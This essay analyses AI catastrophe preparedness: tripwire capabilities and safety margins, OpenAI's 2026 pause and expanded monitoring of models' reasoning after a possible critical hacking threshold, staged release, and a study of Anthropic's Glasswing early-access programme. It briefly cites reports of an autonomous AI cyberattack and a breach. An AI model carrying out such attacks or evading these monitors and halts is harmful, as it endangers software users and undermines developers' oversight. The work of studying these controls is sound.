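If-then commitments prepare for particular capabilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability that triggers the promised measure a tripwire. He wants each one to meet five criteria:

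- A plausible threat model connects it to harm.
- The protections are difficult enough to need planning in advance.
- Without them, there is a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of tests.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

AI-assisted fraud might not meet the damage criterion, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky's six candidates include guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating AI research.

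Karnofsky wants a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests and run the limit eval only on models that pass them. If a model passes the limit eval, no harder test is available, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model has the capability.

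The alarm also has to sound below the dangerous level, because models keep improving between tests and while the developer prepares. If progress is steady,

safety margin = 2^((time between tests + time to respond) / doubling time).

With tests every two months, four months to respond and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin is a factor of about 3.2, so the alarm has to sound at less than a third of the dangerous level. The threshold should be lower still if testers may have missed some of the model's ability.

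Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. With a 24-month response, the margin grows to a factor of about 150. If the danger began when models could do tasks that take a person 40 hours, the tripwire would have to be set at tasks that take 16 minutes, far below what GPT-5 could do in 2025. Some measures may take less than two years, since OpenAI announced tighter safeguards within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. But for protections that take years, work that starts only when a tripwire is reached would finish too late, so Clymer and colleagues treat their thresholds as deadlines for having protections ready.

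### The commitments under pressure

An if-then commitment was tested in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company paused some internal development and started its safety protocols, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). It did so without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, as a safety margin requires.

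OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes tighter security for research and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The same day, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported a pause in some training. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). These measures are costly, but the Hugging Face breach came only weeks earlier, so it is impossible to say how much of the response was due to the threshold.

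OpenAI also began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the highest level. The new rules may be better, but a promise is less reassuring if the company can revise it when it becomes hard to keep. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether models reached the thresholds. Anthropic has also weakened its commitment. Since February 2026, its framework has made any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

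Even if developers act in good faith, the scheme fails for a capability nobody named. There is no test for it that could trigger a response, and nobody has prepared a response. Karnofsky partly covers this by using automated AI research as an early sign of AI that could do research in many other fields. A developer could also promise to act whenever a model is far ahead of the trend on a general index. The index would have flagged Claude Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show what the danger is, so the developer would need a response that works without that information.

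### Measures that need no named threat

In a staged release, a few people use a model first, and the developer widens access if nothing goes wrong. If one stage passes without a serious harm, the 3/n rule for failure-free trials means that a next stage with ten times as many uses could still bring up to about 30 harmful events. A stage with a thousand times as many uses could bring up to about 3,000. Small steps therefore limit the damage from a harm nobody has listed, as long as people notice it quickly and early users resemble later ones. Staged release does not address danger from models that are still in training.

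OpenAI's new system can halt a model in under a minute, even during training, and staff can use it when they see that something is wrong, even if they don't understand the problem. Clymer and colleagues think governments may also need new legal powers to intervene quickly. But a halt order cannot recover a model after someone has stolen or published it.

Incident reporting can pick up harms that the law does not list if the law defines a reportable incident broadly. Mengesha and colleagues list reporting duties that began in California in January 2026 and in the EU in August 2026, and that begin in New York in January 2027. They object that the laws assume someone in government can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If nobody can, reporting incidents faster will not shorten the response.

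Exercises are a cheap way to find such gaps. *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) of the American research organisation RAND, describes exercises in which participants face a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption to list the playbooks and abilities that participants thought they would need. An exercise can quickly reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, but it is weaker evidence that a proposed remedy would work, because its only result is the participants' opinions.

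Stronger general defences are useful even if an AI catastrophe never happens. Better ventilation and protective masks slow almost any airborne infection, whereas a vaccine works against one disease or a few related ones. Repairing a flaw in hospital software prevents both criminals and AI agents from exploiting it. These defences cover many unknown attacks, but only those that spread by infection or through computers, so they would not have prevented damage to the ozone layer.

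### Did early access help defenders?

The best evidence so far on staged release comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic used this programme to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large American members, made up of the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May.

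He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules had barred from its models since September 2025. For each firm, he counted the software flaws made public each month from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated

log(1 + flaws) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access,

where access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The effect of the month removes changes common to both groups, so β measures how much faster disclosures grew at the Glasswing firms. Mosk's estimate was 0.784, which means disclosures rose about 2.2-fold relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. When he pretended that the launch had come a year earlier, he found no effect.

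The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They disclosed an average of less than one flaw a month before the launch, and five of them account for about two-thirds of the group's total. Using only 27 well-known Chinese technology firms lowers the estimated increase from about 120% to 90%, and using 26 large firms outside China instead lowers it to about 40%. The Chinese and non-Chinese comparisons agree better than these figures suggest, because the non-Chinese one stops in May, before Anthropic widened access, and the Chinese one also gives modest increases for the first two months, of roughly 27% and 68%.

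A harder problem is that outside researchers, who had no access to the model, also reported roughly three times as many flaws in Glasswing firms' software. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Something besides early access must have contributed, perhaps AI tools available to everyone. If the newcomers preferred American products to Chinese ones, Mosk's method would wrongly attribute their finds to early access. The firms' own finds are better evidence of its effect. They rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which accounts for about a third of the increase in disclosures.

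Some of the benefit may have spread to firms without access. After the launch, established outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software. Part of the 57% drop may be the continuation of an earlier decline.

Firms did not become noticeably slower at repairing the flaws that outsiders reported, but Mosk could observe only disclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still secret. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take 21 months, though other organisations may have found some of them. Defenders may now be limited by how fast they can repair flaws rather than how fast they can find them.

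The study does not show that attacks fell. Attackers had exploited 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number exploited did not detectably change relative to the large firms outside China. If a firm goes from 100 disclosed flaws to 200 and attackers still exploit two, the share halves but its customers are no safer. Because the counts are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. He also could not see whether users installed the repairs.

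The advantage may not last. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that leading Chinese models hack about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. His study covers a period when attackers lacked Mythos Preview, so it cannot show who gains once both sides have equally good models.

Glasswing also depended on knowing which danger to prepare for. Anthropic expected attacks on software, so it could give large software makers early access. If a harm were not on a developer's list, the developer could still release a model slowly but would not know which defenders should get it first.

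### How much to do before the evidence arrives

These preparations cost little compared with stopping AI development. The dispute over whether to go that far before anyone has proved the danger depends heavily on how reliable the warnings are. Suppose there is a chance p that the danger is real, and a chance q that a real danger gives warning in time to act. Acting costs C and a catastrophe costs L. Someone who acts now pays C whether or not the danger is real. Someone who waits pays C only after a timely warning, but pays L if the danger is real and the warning fails. If acting prevents the catastrophe, acting now is better when

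L / C > (1/p − q) / (1 − q).

The table uses a 10% chance that the danger is real.

| Chance of a timely warning | How many times worse than the cost of acting the catastrophe must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 41% | 16 |
| 80% | 46 |
| 95% | 181 |

If acting, whether now or later, would prevent only half of such catastrophes, every figure in the right-hand column doubles. Two people can therefore agree about the size of the danger and still disagree about a pause, because one of them trusts warnings more or doubts that a pause would work.

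Bensinger and colleagues, who want a pause now, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it took two decades. With so much at stake, even a small chance that warnings fail favours acting before any appear. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan would make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and rely on "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on nuclear strategy. Making research public would reduce the advantage of secret projects, but it would also help anyone who planned to break the agreement.

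RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises, aims to keep options open. RAND sees five unsettled questions:

- how close the danger is
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree on restraint
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone could suppress another country's programme.

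The answers would favour different strategies, from American dominance to a verified global moratorium. RAND therefore wants the country to pay now for what several of these strategies would need, including safety research, knowledge of where computing power is, technology to verify agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. In the formula, this spending raises q, because a prepared government can use a shorter warning. But the government must still decide to use these tools, and it might never agree to halt AI if Irving is right that experts will keep disagreeing about the evidence.

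A third group would strengthen society without slowing AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make the AI ecosystem more resilient and to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the technology develops. Another paper from RAND likewise focuses more on how people use AI, and on the society around it, than on how companies develop models. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer defences against specific risks, also belong in this group.

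False alarms count most heavily against a pause. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, nine pauses in ten would be unnecessary. False alarms count least against Resilience, because stronger hospitals and safer software are useful anyway. Freedom of Action falls in between, since some of its spending, such as on technology to verify a treaty, would be wasted if no treaty were signed.

A pause would also delay whatever medical and scientific benefits more advanced AI would bring. Karnofsky counts such losses against any protection, and in principle wants it to prevent more harm than it causes. A halt to only the most advanced development would do less harm, because people could keep using existing models. Staged release also withholds benefits, though fewer of them, since firms outside Glasswing had to defend themselves with weaker tools.

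Competition makes it hard for a single company or country to sustain restraint. A rival that skipped OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead could do about a fifth more work with the same chips. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds cooperative development most effective when there is plenty of time and AI is easier to align. When time is short and cooperation looks unlikely, a strategy of national advantage becomes more viable. Short timelines therefore make a pause more urgent but also make it harder to agree on one. Resilience avoids much of this difficulty because a country can repair its own software and improve its own hospitals without other countries' consent.

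Resilience is weakest against harms too fast or too large for recovery. RAND's argument that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe is right for a long power cut or a damaging epidemic, but recovery requires enough surviving people and institutions. Clymer and colleagues argue that once models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, caution is needed until someone has shown that society could withstand such attacks. That puts the burden of proof on developers who want to continue. Freedom of Action could support a halt before an irreversible harm, but only if the warning came in time and the government used it. A pause does not depend on a warning, but it has to hold in every country able to build the dangerous system, and nobody has yet shown how to achieve that.
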